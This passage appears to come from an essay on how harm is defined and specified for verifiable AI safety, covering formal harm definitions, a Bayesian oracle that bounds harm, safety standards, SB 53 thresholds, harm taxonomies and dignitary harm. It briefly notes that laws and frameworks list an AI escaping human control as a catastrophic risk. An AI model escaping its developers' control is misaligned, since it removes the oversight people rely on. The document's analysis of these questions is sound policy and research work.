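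Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a system that maximises any objective scoring only actions and outcomes will choose needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, even if its developers retrain it. In a model of doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the treatment's effect. These results are a good reason to include a definition like theirs in a specification.

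The harm to the clinic's patient depends on the default action. If the default is no treatment, she would have stayed ill, with a utility of 0, so the harm is zero. If the default is the same treatment with questions on a screen, the harm is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the default is whatever the clinic's guidelines prescribe, and they prescribe the loudspeaker, the harm is again zero because the formula compares the action with itself.

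Beckers and colleagues object to this last kind of result. They argue that a doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare allergic reaction has harmed the patient, even though following the guidelines is the obvious default. Richens and colleagues reply that the zero means only that an action is no more harmful than itself, and that to judge whether the treatment harmed the patient, one should compare it with no treatment. They are correct, but their reply leaves the choice of comparison to the person asking. For the humiliated patient, no treatment would also be the wrong comparison, because the benefit of the antibiotic would mask the harm.

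Their definition does have an advantage for cases like hers. The utility U takes the action as an input, so it can register humiliation even if the outcome variable records only illness and recovery. The modellers can give recovery a utility of 0.8 after the loudspeaker and 1 after the screen. This works only if the model treats these as different actions. If it records both as "dispense antibiotic", recovery gets the same utility in both cases.

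### Harm as an event with a probability

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) treat harm as a yes-or-no variable H without defining it. They ask how to bound the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is true.

Their system holds many theories and gives each a weight, which rises or falls with the evidence. Each theory predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. The system ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction c of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps. Averaging the predictions would be risky, because the true theory may be one of the few that predict disaster.

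Suppose three theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and give harm a probability of 1%, 5% and 40%, respectively. If the cutoff c is 0.2, the system drops the theory with the lowest weight and the bound is 5%. If c is 0.05, it keeps all three and the bound is 40%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm stays below the bound at all times if c is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial weight. If that weight was 0.1 and the operator wants 99% confidence, c has to be below 0.001.

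Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine that explodes if a reward is too high. When they made the system cautious by setting c very low, it rejected almost every action. Their simpler bound requires independent observations from an unchanging source, an assumption they consider unrealistic.

To use this method, developers need a process that generates data about harm, but they don't have to write down a rule about it. Bengio and colleagues leave that process to future work. Suppose the clinic uses its incident reports, and the form has boxes for falls, infections and wrong drugs. Nobody reports humiliations, so the theories that fit the data give the loudspeaker a low probability of harm. The bound is therefore also low, and it is correct for the incidents on the form.

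Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar gap between harm that occurs and harm that someone records. As long as the records are accurate, the data can't distinguish a theory about harm from a theory about records of harm. Once the records fail, the data favour the theory about records. For example, one theory might count humiliation as harm and predict a report after 30% of visits, while another predicts a report after 1%. If both start with equal weight, 20 visits without a report reduce the first theory to about a thousandth of the weight of the second. Unrecorded humiliations therefore increase the system's confidence that nothing is wrong. A low c can keep both theories under consideration, but this is guaranteed only until the records first fail, and the clinic's form was faulty from the start.

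The method has an advantage over a fixed list of outcomes because it can include several interpretations of "harm" at once, including one that covers humiliation. But that interpretation must start with some weight, since evidence cannot raise a weight of zero. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to translate ordinary language about harm into a formal variable.

### One outcome variable and one scale

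Dalrymple and colleagues state in their appendix that modellers lose no generality by using a single outcome variable with values from 0 to 1, because they can always "package up" several outcomes into one variable.

Health and privacy can become one variable without losing information, if its values are pairs such as "recovered, humiliated". Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the results as long as it keeps their order, because the definition depends only on which of two utilities is higher.

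But using utilities is a substantial assumption. If each outcome has a number, then for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Suppose the patient can't rank three days of illness with the humiliation against seven days without it. If the two were equal, shortening either illness by an hour would make it the better choice. She may well still be unable to rank them after that change, and then no pair of numbers represents her view. Some philosophers call such values incommensurable, and they are common in disputes about culture.

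A single scale also lets a gain in one respect offset a loss in another. Suppose the default is 0.9, for a slow recovery in privacy. A new drug works so quickly that recovery with the humiliation scores 0.95. This is above the default, so H1 fails and there is no harm under the definition, although the same drug with a private screen would have scored 1. Richens and colleagues criticise the definition with a similar case, in which Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve gives him the same amount out of pity. Bob ends up with as much money as he had before, so under the definition, with the obvious default, the theft did him no harm.

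Modellers could give health and privacy separate utilities and defaults, and report harm when either utility falls below its default. This would register the humiliation without ranking it against illness. It would also report harm for every scar left by life-saving surgery, so somebody would have to decide which harms are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition "just a starting point" and expect it to be very difficult to apply to a complex world model.

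### How to choose the variables

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that the equations of a causal model are objective but the choice of variables is partly subjective. Once modellers have chosen the variables, the world determines how those variables affect one another, but no single set of variables is the right one. After a serious road accident, an engineer might blame the road design, a sociologist the nearby pub and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each answer is reasonable and calls for a different model.

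Halpern and Hitchcock still expect people to justify their models, as a lawyer would have to in court when blaming an accident on faulty brakes. Defaults also need justification, because "normal" can mean what usually happens, what convention expects or what morality requires. In a clinic that always uses the loudspeaker, the usual practice conflicts with what morality requires, and using one or the other as the default leads to opposite answers about whether the patient was harmed.

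Woodward (2016), in *The problem of variable choice*, agrees that different variables lead to different causal conclusions, but argues that some choices are better than others and defends several criteria for choosing. One criterion, which *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* attributes to Woodward and others, concerns what it means to change a variable. For example, total cholesterol is a poor choice for studying heart disease because raising either of two types of cholesterol raises the total, and the two types affect the heart differently.

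Humiliation has the same defect, because one could prevent it by using a screen, by emptying the waiting room or by sedating the patient until she no longer minds. "Questions over a loudspeaker with other people present" is a better variable because it is clear how to change it. So the criterion helps modellers who already want to include the harm choose a variable for it, but gives them no reason to include it, since a model that contains only the drug, the dose and the recovery can also meet the criterion.

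*A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* (2025) argues that scientists should justify their variables by the limits of the measurements, data and modelling techniques available to them. By that standard, a clinic explaining an infection can reasonably include laboratory results and leave out humiliation, which it has no instrument to measure. In a safety specification, the same standard would exclude the harms that are hardest to measure, however serious they are.

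### Whether harm can ever be completely specified

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no choice of variables could be enough. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy of harm, H(O), measures how uncertain one is about whether a case is harmful before knowing anything about it. The mutual information, I(O; I), measures how much of that uncertainty the system's specification removes. Young's theorem states that whenever the truth about harm lies outside the system, the specification falls short:

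I(O; I) < H(O)

The proof sketch is by contradiction. A perfect specification would determine harm completely, but harm is external to the system and so contains information that the specification lacks.

The first step doesn't follow, because a system can have complete information about a fact outside it. Whether penicillin would harm a patient depends on her body, which is outside the clinic's computer. Suppose that penicillin would harm only the patients who are allergic to it and all of those, that half of the patients are allergic, and that the records are right about all of them. The entropy of whether a patient would be harmed is then 1 bit, and the records supply the whole bit. Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain everything about its territory, but a map can still show correctly which towns are on the coast. Real medical records do contain mistakes, but that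 doesn't follow from the allergy being outside the computer.

Young has a better point about meaning. If half of the public counts humiliation as harm and half does not, no single rule can agree with everyone. Young calls this kind of ambiguity semantic entropy, and conjectures that while any remains, no formal system can guarantee alignment with the truth about harm. The supporting argument infers from H(O) being above zero that the specification must fall short of it, and the penicillin case refutes that step too. A clinic can also respond to the disagreement by protecting patients from anything either group counts as harm. Young acknowledges that other researchers could challenge the proof's assumptions about formal systems and external reference.

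A weaker result does hold. Rules written in a model's terms can't separate situations that share a model state, as with the two valleys, and one can calculate how many errors this forces. For each model state s, let P(s) be its probability and q(s) the share of cases in that state that involve harm. At best, a rule is wrong about the smaller group in each state:

lowest possible error rate = Σ P(s) × min{q(s), 1 − q(s)}

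This is above zero whenever some state that actually occurs contains both harmful and harmless cases.

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 visits that all look the same in its model, with the right drug and a full recovery. The system used the loudspeaker in 400 of them and humiliated 300 patients. A rule that always reports no harm is wrong 300 times, and a rule that always reports harm is wrong 700 times, so no rule based on this model can have an error rate below 30%. The entropy of harm is about 0.88 bits, and the model's variables do not reduce it. Young's inequality therefore holds for this clinic, but the cause is a missing variable that somebody could add.

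If the modellers add a variable for the loudspeaker, the best rule reports harm in those 400 visits and is wrong about 100 of them, an error rate of 10%. The errors are all false alarms, and they inconvenience the clinic very little because it can switch to the screen.

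## Lists of harm categories and who writes them

The clinic's modellers could add a variable for the loudspeaker because somebody had already identified humiliation as a harm. Most modellers take their harm ontology, including its definitions, from a standard, a statute, a company policy or a published taxonomy.

Lists of harm categories range from a single entry to hundreds, and they don't all list the same kind of thing. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that people often use "hazard", "harm" and "risk" interchangeably. A hazard is a source of harm, a harm is the bad outcome itself, and a risk takes in how likely and how severe that outcome is. The hazards on a long list can therefore all lead to the same two harms, usually deaths and financial losses.

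### Harm in safety standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a joint guide for people who write safety standards, *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51. Its definition of harm covers damage to property and the environment as well as "injury or damage to the health of people".

That wording is wider than the 1999 edition's, which had "physical injury". Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, still gives the old version. ISO's standard for medical devices now has the wider definition too, a change that Outsourced Pharma (2021) calls subtle but very important. Under the current text, a device that causes depression does harm. The definition still doesn't cover the patient whom the clinic questioned over a loudspeaker, because she was humiliated but her health didn't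 suffer.

Small changes in wording can add or remove whole classes of victim. The IEC's Guide 116, as quoted in a second Electropedia entry, defines harm as "physical injury or damage to persons, property, and livestock". This version adds livestock and drops the environment. Britain's product safety regulator uses a broader definition in its risk lexicon. OPSS (2021) covers adverse effects on individuals, animals, infrastructure, businesses and the environment, with a note that includes mental and social harm.

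A joint working group from ISO's consumer policy committee and an IEC safety committee prepared Guide 51. At least 75% of the national standards bodies that voted had to approve it before publication. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk by "the current values of society", but society takes part only through those bodies, so the families with graves above the reservoir would have had to persuade one of them. ISO/IEC state that "safe" means protected from "recognized hazards", and that the public is mistaken in taking it to mean protected from all hazards. They have been conducting a periodic review of the text since October 2024, but it remains the base document. IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplements it.

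Guide 51 also lets standards writers cover only harm to people, leaving out property and the environment. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, does this by defining harm as "physical injury or damage to the health of persons", according to *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean glossary of the standard's terms. The standard also covers only hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour", so it excludes harm done by a system that works as designed.

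ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of the standard, also excludes fire, toxicity and radiation unless a malfunction of the electronics directly causes them. It doesn't cover electronic systems unique to special vehicles, such as vehicles designed for drivers with disabilities. The 2018 edition is still the published one, although ISO is reviewing it.

### Curves that count deaths

Some lists of harms have only one entry. ARIA's October 2024 call for proposals asked researchers how to find out which risks a society will accept, and suggested societal risk curves as one way to express the answer. Engineers usually draw these as F-N curves, which count only deaths. For each number N, the curve gives F(N), the expected number of events per year that kill at least N people. Regulators draw a limit, and a plant passes if its curve stays below it.

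Suppose that a spill from the hydroelectric dam would kill 50 people downstream. Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that an accident with 50 or more deaths should be rarer than 1 in 5,000 per year. The proved bounds for the dam were 1 in 50,000 for plan A and 1 in 20,000 for plan B, so both plans pass. A guideline that Dutch authorities have used for hazardous installations is much stricter about large accidents:

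F(N) ≤ 0.001 / N²

For 50 deaths, the limit is 0.001 / 2,500, or 1 in 2.5 million per year. Neither bound is low enough to show that a plan meets it. Squaring N means that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. The choice to square N is a judgement about how much worse one large disaster is than many small ones, and nobody can derive it from the physics of dams.

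The curve starts at one death, so it can't show the flooding of the burial ground. ARIA wanted researchers to extend and adapt the curves for high-stakes AI, so it didn't regard deaths as the final measure of harm. The same call offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams, partly for work on how the public could deliberate about safety specifications. But anything researchers add to the horizontal axis has to be countable, and it isn't obvious how many flooded cemeteries should count as equivalent to one death.

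### Thresholds for frontier AI

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). These duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

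The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the casualty threshold as 50 or more people. It also lists help with weapons, autonomous crime and escape from human control as catastrophic risks in their own right. Under the statute, the deaths or losses must result from one of these. A model's escape from its developer's control would not meet the definition unless it carried a risk of casualties or losses on the required scale.

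The Center for AI Safety notes in *AI Safety Newsletter #63* that those casualties or losses must also come from a single incident. If a model contributed to 40 serious injuries in each of a thousand incidents, 40,000 people would be hurt without any incident reaching the threshold.

Legislators lowered the threshold for catastrophic harm while they were drafting the law. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier version with a threshold of more than 100 people, and a later analysis by the same committee gives more than 50. A law with a threshold needs a specific number, and legislators settled this one by negotiation, not in response to any change in AI models.

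The European Union had a sharper dispute over its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act defines systemic risk partly by effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Early drafts of the code listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every provider of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft, of March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. Civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that this made the protection of fundamental rights optional. Supporters of the shorter list could point out that the Act also requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and that much discrimination comes from ordinary software.

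The final code, published in July 2025, is a compromise. Providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether their model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and the environment. A harm to dignity therefore gets a full assessment only if the provider first identifies it as systemic.

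AI companies' own frameworks are even narrower. When SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered similar risks, plus harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind had added manipulation a few months after OpenAI, a company with much the same technology, removed persuasion from its tracked categories and left it to other policies.

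OpenAI's framework states its criteria for tracking a risk. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do in 2021, and its harm must be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Requiring measurability is sensible in a policy that triggers safeguards at measured levels of capability, but it excludes any harm that nobody can measure, however severe.

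### Taxonomies that try to include everything

Researchers who study the social effects of AI have produced much longer lists. Renee Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 publications and sorted the harms in them into five groups:

- representational harms, such as demeaning or erasing a social group
- allocative harms, such as lost opportunities or money
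- quality-of-service harms, where a system works worse for some people than for others
- interpersonal harms, including violations of privacy and loss of control over one's life
- social system harms, which include cultural and environmental harms by name.

The clinic's patient could find her complaint under interpersonal harms, and the families could find theirs under cultural harm.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), by Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets out the AI Harm Framework, which helps analysts record incidents consistently. Tangible harms can be verified by an observer, and include injury, financial loss and damage to property or the natural environment. Intangible harms, such as violations of privacy or civil rights, can't be directly observed. To record any harm, an analyst needs an AI system, an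 identifiable person or thing that was harmed, and a direct link between the two. These requirements keep speculation out of the records, but they also make harm with thousands of small causes hard to record.

For the first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, published in August 2024, Peter Slattery and colleagues collected 777 risks from 43 existing frameworks. They grouped these risks into seven domains, including discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. The repository therefore omitted any harm that all 43 frameworks had missed.

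| List | Dignitary harm | Cultural harm | Ecological harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 | Only if health suffers | Only through damage to property or the environment | Yes |
| ISO 26262 | Only if health suffers | No | No |
| F-N curves | No | No | No |
| SB 53 | No | Only as property damage above $1 billion in one incident | Only as property damage above $1 billion in one incident |
| EU code of practice | If the provider identifies a systemic risk to fundamental rights | Not named; could count as a risk to society | If the provider identifies a systemic risk to the environment |
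| Company frameworks, January 2026 | No category | No category | No category |
| Shelby and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CSET framework | Largely, as intangible harm | Not named | Yes, as tangible harm |
| MIT repository | Largely, under discrimination, toxicity and privacy | In part, as the devaluation of human work and culture | Yes |

Cultural harm is covered least, and only Shelby and colleagues give it its own category. Under most of the other lists, the flooded burial ground would count as damaged land, if it counted at all. Guide 51 and every broad taxonomy have an entry for ecological harm, but a word such as "environment" does little to specify which changes count as damage.

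A longer list does not by itself give a verifier anything to prove. None of the broad taxonomies comes with state variables or thresholds, and entries such as "erasing a social group" are hard to turn into formulas. The taxonomies are more useful at an earlier stage, when modellers could check, for each of the 777 entries, whether their model has any variable that the harm would change. That would be tedious, but it would probably have turned up the car's footage of the clinic door.

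### How values enter a list

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) offers a way to trace how a list came to favour some people over others. It calls a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain people in favour of others, and it distinguishes three sources of bias. Preexisting bias comes from attitudes and institutions that existed before the system. Technical bias comes from the constraints of the technology, or from turning human matters into something a computer can process. Emergent bias appears after the design is finished, when knowledge, users or values change.

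ISO 26262 is an example of all three. "Car safety" meant preventing crashes long before the standard existed, so a definition restricted to bodily harm seemed natural to the vehicle engineers who wrote it. This preexisting assumption was reasonable for the standard's original purpose.

The technical source lies in how engineers use the definition. They grade each hazardous event in three ways:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal)
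- exposure, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability)
- controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The grades determine how rigorous the development process must be, on a scale from A to D. If none of the grades is zero, engineers can add the numbers. A total of 10 requires level D, 9 requires C, 8 requires B and 7 requires A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. A brake failure at motorway speed might be S3, E4 and C3, for a total of 10 and level D.

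Suppose a software fault makes the self-driving car publish its film of people entering the addiction clinic. This is a malfunction, so it passes the standard's first test. But because nobody is injured, the severity is S0 and the standard requires no safety level. The engineers could build on doctors' scales for grading injuries, but they had no similar scale for exposing someone's addiction to their employer, and the method can't account for a harm without a grade.

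The emergent source is the change in cars since ISO published the first edition in 2011, when few of them filmed the street continuously. Cars now have many more cameras, but the definition of harm has stayed the same. The result is biased in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense only if the discrimination is unfair as well as systematic. If another law protected the clinic's patients, leaving them out of a brake standard would not be unfair to them.

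Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999) focuses more on what happens once a classification is in use. Its case studies include the international classification of diseases, race classification under apartheid and a catalogue of nursing work. They argue that every category favours some point of view and silences another, and that people stop noticing a classification once forms, software and training depend on it. An engineer who correctly enters S0 on a worksheet for the published film is applying a decision about the patients' dignity that the people who wrote the severity scale made years earlier. A verifier that takes its specification from that worksheet would add another layer between the decision and anyone who could question it.

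Bowker and Star don't conclude that every omission should be repaired. In the nursing case, researchers at the University of Iowa listed what nurses do, including comforting patients, so that hospitals would recognise it as work. The same list could help managers monitor nurses and cut the time they spend on each task. Lucy Suchman and Terry Winograd also disputed in the 1990s whether explicit categories mainly serve the people in charge. In the clinic case, too, adding a variable for whether someone in view is visiting an addiction clinic would require the car to collect the very information that patients want kept private. A rule that all footage be deleted every night would protect them better without needing that variable.

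### The case for a narrow list

People who write narrow lists of harms usually know what they are leaving out. ISO/IEC recommend that each specialised standard deal only with specific aspects of safety and refer to wider standards for the rest. ISO notes that other safety standards can complement ISO 26262. It is somewhat unfair to criticise ISO 26262 for not protecting dignity, which is outside its scope.

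On this view, one should judge the rules as a whole. If hackers steal the car's footage, a separate vehicle cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, requires engineers to rate the damage to privacy as well as to safety. If the owner sells the footage, data protection law applies, and in Europe that law is fairly strict. Each rule is narrow, but someone who is harmed may find one that applies.

Narrow lists are also easier to measure and enforce. A regulator can find out whether more than 50 people were seriously injured in an incident, and a court can review the finding. If SB 53 had required developers to prevent "harm to human dignity", companies would reasonably have asked what they had to do differently, and inspectors might have disagreed. Officials can sometimes accept a vague term, as in a 2011 US executive order that lets federal agencies consider human dignity without quantifying it,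 but a verifier needs a definite condition to check.

Legitimacy is perhaps the best argument for keeping a standard's list of harms narrow. Specialists in brake electronics have no particular authority to decide what respect for a person requires. If they wrote a formula for dignity into their standard, they would be settling a moral question in a technical committee, and manufacturers could cite the certificate as evidence that they had dealt with it. Openly omitting dignity at least leaves the question to legislatures and courts.

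Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, resist this division of labour for AI safety as a field. They argue that the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and economic harm. They observe that many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice treat the field as concerned with catastrophes or as a branch of safety engineering. The boundary matters because it affects whom governments consult as experts, what researchers read and which projects get money. Their argument about the field doesn't imply that each standard within it should cover every harm, but it does count against reserving the name "AI safety" for the narrow lists and treating everything else as less important.

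### When the other laws are missing

Narrow lists of harms are defensible only if other rules effectively cover the harms they leave out. The car's certificate is valid wherever the car is driven, because it concerns the car's behaviour in a model, but a country's data protection law applies only within its borders. If the manufacturer exports the car to a country with no such law, the proof about collisions may still hold, but nothing protects the people at the clinic door. The buyer may not notice that this protection is missing.

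This problem isn't limited to countries with weak institutions. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the UK Parliament, describes British law on AI as "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some AI harms, but no single body coordinates them, and the committee found that people will suffer harm without being able to get redress. Its chair, Alex Sobel, went further in the UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), saying that no country has an approach to AI that is fit for purpose. A politician's sweeping statement at the launch of a report isn't strong evidence about every country, but the finding about Britain is enough to show that a standards committee can't assume other laws will cover the harms it leaves out.

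ISO/IEC Guide 51 advises against using "safe" as a description and suggests naming the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" for "safety helmet". Guaranteed safe AI could adopt the same rule. The car would then carry a certificate of collision avoidance, and the dam a certificate of flood control. This wouldn't protect the patients or the graves, but officials would be less likely to assume that a certificate covers harms nobody asked the verifier to check.

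A more ambitious remedy is for legislatures to say which harms matter. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report of 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The others include the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and the lack of power to halt deployment. It makes sense to put definitions first, because an independent verifier needs to know what it is verifying, and an official with the power to stop a system needs grounds for using it. Companies' own frameworks now often settle which risks society should accept, and the committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide instead.

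Agreeing on a definition will be hard. In *AI safety*, a briefing for members of the Commons, Rough (2026) reports continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee doubts that one instrument can do everything and suggests that five approaches may be needed together, including a duty on developers to prevent harm and a framework of digital rights. Its position is close to the defence of narrow lists, except that the committee asks the government to explain how the laws fit together instead of assuming that they do.

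### Harm in local terms

Even a good national definition would be general, and *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (Kennedy and Vargas Campos, 2024) argues that general categories fail when people try to apply them in particular settings. The paper takes the term "vernacularization" from the legal anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who used it for the way communities take up human rights and rework them in their own terms. In vernacularization, the community decides what the categories mean, whereas in translation, specialists bring a fixed doctrine to a new place and the people there receive it.

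Their main example is education. In schools, people accept more surveillance by teachers than they would from strangers, and teachers routinely share sensitive information with parents. But pupils also need to be able to make mistakes in front of others without lasting consequences. Suppose that an AI tutor reports a pupil's poor marks to her parents and keeps a permanent record of her every wrong answer that the whole class can see. A general rule against sharing personal data would forbid both. A rule that protected only sensitive data might allow the list of wrong answers because it can seem trivial. People at the school could explain that reporting marks to parents is normal but that showing the class a pupil's every mistake is cruel.

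This matters for verification because a specification needs exact definitions, and local differences show up in those definitions. One could write a separate specification for each setting and reuse the world model and verifier where they still apply. This would be expensive, and Kennedy and Vargas Campos note that sectors such as education often lack the money and trained staff to do the work themselves. More powerful organisations may then do it for them. François and colleagues, reporting on a meeting of more than 45 AI specialists, similarly found too few ways for the communities most affected by AI to take part, and listed expanded harm taxonomies as a research priority.

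Unequal power within communities is a weakness of local control. The clinic's managers are local too, and they might say that asking questions over the loudspeaker is normal there. Kennedy and Vargas Campos want a participatory process, which would include the patients, but a patient who is ashamed of her incontinence may not want to raise it at a public meeting. A general rule written by strangers, such as a right to medical privacy, could protect her better than a list written by her neighbours.

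## Dignitary harm

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to decide who gets a hardship payment. The office could seat each applicant in a closed booth, where she tells the system what she earns and why she can't afford food, and holds her bank statement up to a camera. Or it could make her do this at a counter in a crowded hall, where others can see and hear her. Either way, the interview takes ten minutes, the same answers go into the file, and she gets the same decision at noon on Friday.

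Most people would say that using the hall wrongs the applicants, while using the booth doesn't. Dignitary harm is an injury to a person's standing as someone owed respect, and it can occur without bodily or financial loss. The applicants in the hall suffer neither kind of loss, like the patient whom the clinic questioned over a loudspeaker.

### Distress, privacy and unequal results

Dignitary harm often comes with distress, but either can occur alone. A woman may cry when the office politely refuses her because her income is £2 over the limit, though nobody has slighted her. A man who has applied in the hall every winter for ten years may no longer feel distressed, but he suffers the same dignitary harm as the applicants who blush.

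Dignitary harm also differs from loss of privacy, since either can happen without the other. A neighbour who happens to see an applicant walk into the office learns that she is poor, but the office hasn't demeaned her. A clerk who tells her in a closed room that people like her always lie demeans her without revealing anything to anyone.

The harm also does not depend on unequal results. In the hall, everyone receives what the rules promise, yet the harm still occurs. If the office ran short of money and drew lots, some applicants would get nothing, but the lottery would treat them as equals.

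Citron and Solove (2022), in *Privacy Harms*, sort the harms of privacy violations into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Dignity isn't a separate type, but it is part of several of them. For example, they write that discrimination leaves people knowing that others see them as "not worthy of respect". A model with a variable for each of the seven types would register much of the harm in the hall, such as the embarrassment and the gossip. It could easily miss the harm to the man who no longer feels embarrassed, especially if his neighbours have known for years that he is poor.

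Some philosophers would say that the office wrongs him without harming him. *Defending Dignity* (Dan-Cohen, 2002) describes growing disaffection with the harm principle, which limits the criminal law to conduct that harms others. A safety specification can forbid wrongs as well as harms, so the label matters little as long as the model can represent what happened to him. It matters more if modellers rely on the formal definition by Beckers and colleagues, which counts an event as harmful only if it leads to an outcome worse than the default. His outcome is a payment on Friday, the same as it would have been after an interview in the booth, so under that definition he was not harmed.

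### What a model would need

At noon on Friday, the hall and the booth have produced the same state, in which the same people have the same money and the same files. If the model logs every interview as "ask, answer, decide", the logs also match. As with the two valleys, no specification can then distinguish the two procedures.

The modellers first need a record of the history. Let e(t) be 1 if the system asks about money at time t while other people can hear, and 0 otherwise. The modellers can then add a flag, h, which starts at 0 and follows this rule:

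h(t + 1) = max{h(t), e(t)}

Once e has been 1, h stays at 1. By Friday, the people from the hall have h = 1 and the people from the booth have h = 0, so a specification can distinguish between them. The flag is simple to program, but somebody has to decide that earshot matters and give the system a way to detect it.

The model also needs a variable for consent. A campaigner against poverty might ask for the hall because she wants the queue to hear her story. The flag is 1 for her too, although the office has done what she wanted. A signature can be very weak evidence of consent. Citron and Solove cite research on Black mothers in the United States who had to sign a sweeping waiver of their privacy rights when they applied for public assistance. If the benefits office pays only people who sign, everyone in the hall will have signed. Recording whether an applicant could have had a booth without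 waiting longer would be more informative.

The hardest part is a rule for social meaning. Few air passengers feel demeaned by emptying their pockets in front of strangers, because everyone who flies has to do it. New citizens may regard swearing an oath aloud before an audience as an honour. A procedure's meaning depends on local custom, who else has to go through it and why somebody chose it. If a burst pipe had closed the booths for a week, applicants might put up with the hall as bad luck. If managers had chosen the hall to shame people out of applying, asking the same questions there would express contempt. The evidence of that motive might be in the minutes of a meeting months earlier, which a model of the interviews would not include.

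The table shows how four procedures would fare under five specifications. In the last procedure, the applicant has a private booth, but the system opens every interview by telling her that most applicants lie. Everyone in the hall has signed a consent form, and only the campaigner could have had a booth instead.

| Specification | Booth | Hall | Hall at the campaigner's request | Booth with accusation |
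|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision, on time | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Also no questions about money in others' hearing | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Same, except with a signed form | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same, except with a signed form and a booth available without a longer wait | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Same, plus a ban on accusing applicants of lying | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

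Only the last specification gives the answers that most people would give. A few modest variables are enough for these cases, so critics who say that nobody can formalise dignity go too far. But whoever wrote that specification had to know about the campaigner and the accusation beforehand. The ban also covers just one insult, so the system could sigh audibly when an applicant comes back for a second payment and still pass.

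Modellers who can't directly observe disrespect at the hall might use a fall in applications as a proxy, because shame keeps some people from applying. This proxy would fail if people were hungry enough to apply anyway.

American courts often require a tangible loss before they will hear a privacy case, so they have accepted some odd proxies for privacy harm. In one case that Citron and Solove discuss, iPhone owners complained that Apple's system let apps collect their personal data without consent. The court accepted that they had alleged harm because sending the data drained their batteries and used up storage, though Citron and Solove point out that this wasn't why the owners had sued. If modellers based a variable on that ruling, their specification would protect battery life, and an app that collected the same data more efficiently would score better.

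Better legal categories might not be enough either. According to *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025), empirical research suggests that people experience privacy harms very differently from how frameworks based on US case law describe them.

### How US regulators have counted dignity

US federal agencies have to estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations, in money where they can. In January 2011, President Obama's Executive Order 13563 allowed but did not require them to consider human dignity, fairness, equity and the way gains and losses are distributed, even though such values are "difficult or impossible to quantify". The mention of human dignity was new, according to *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) by Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations when Obama issued the order.

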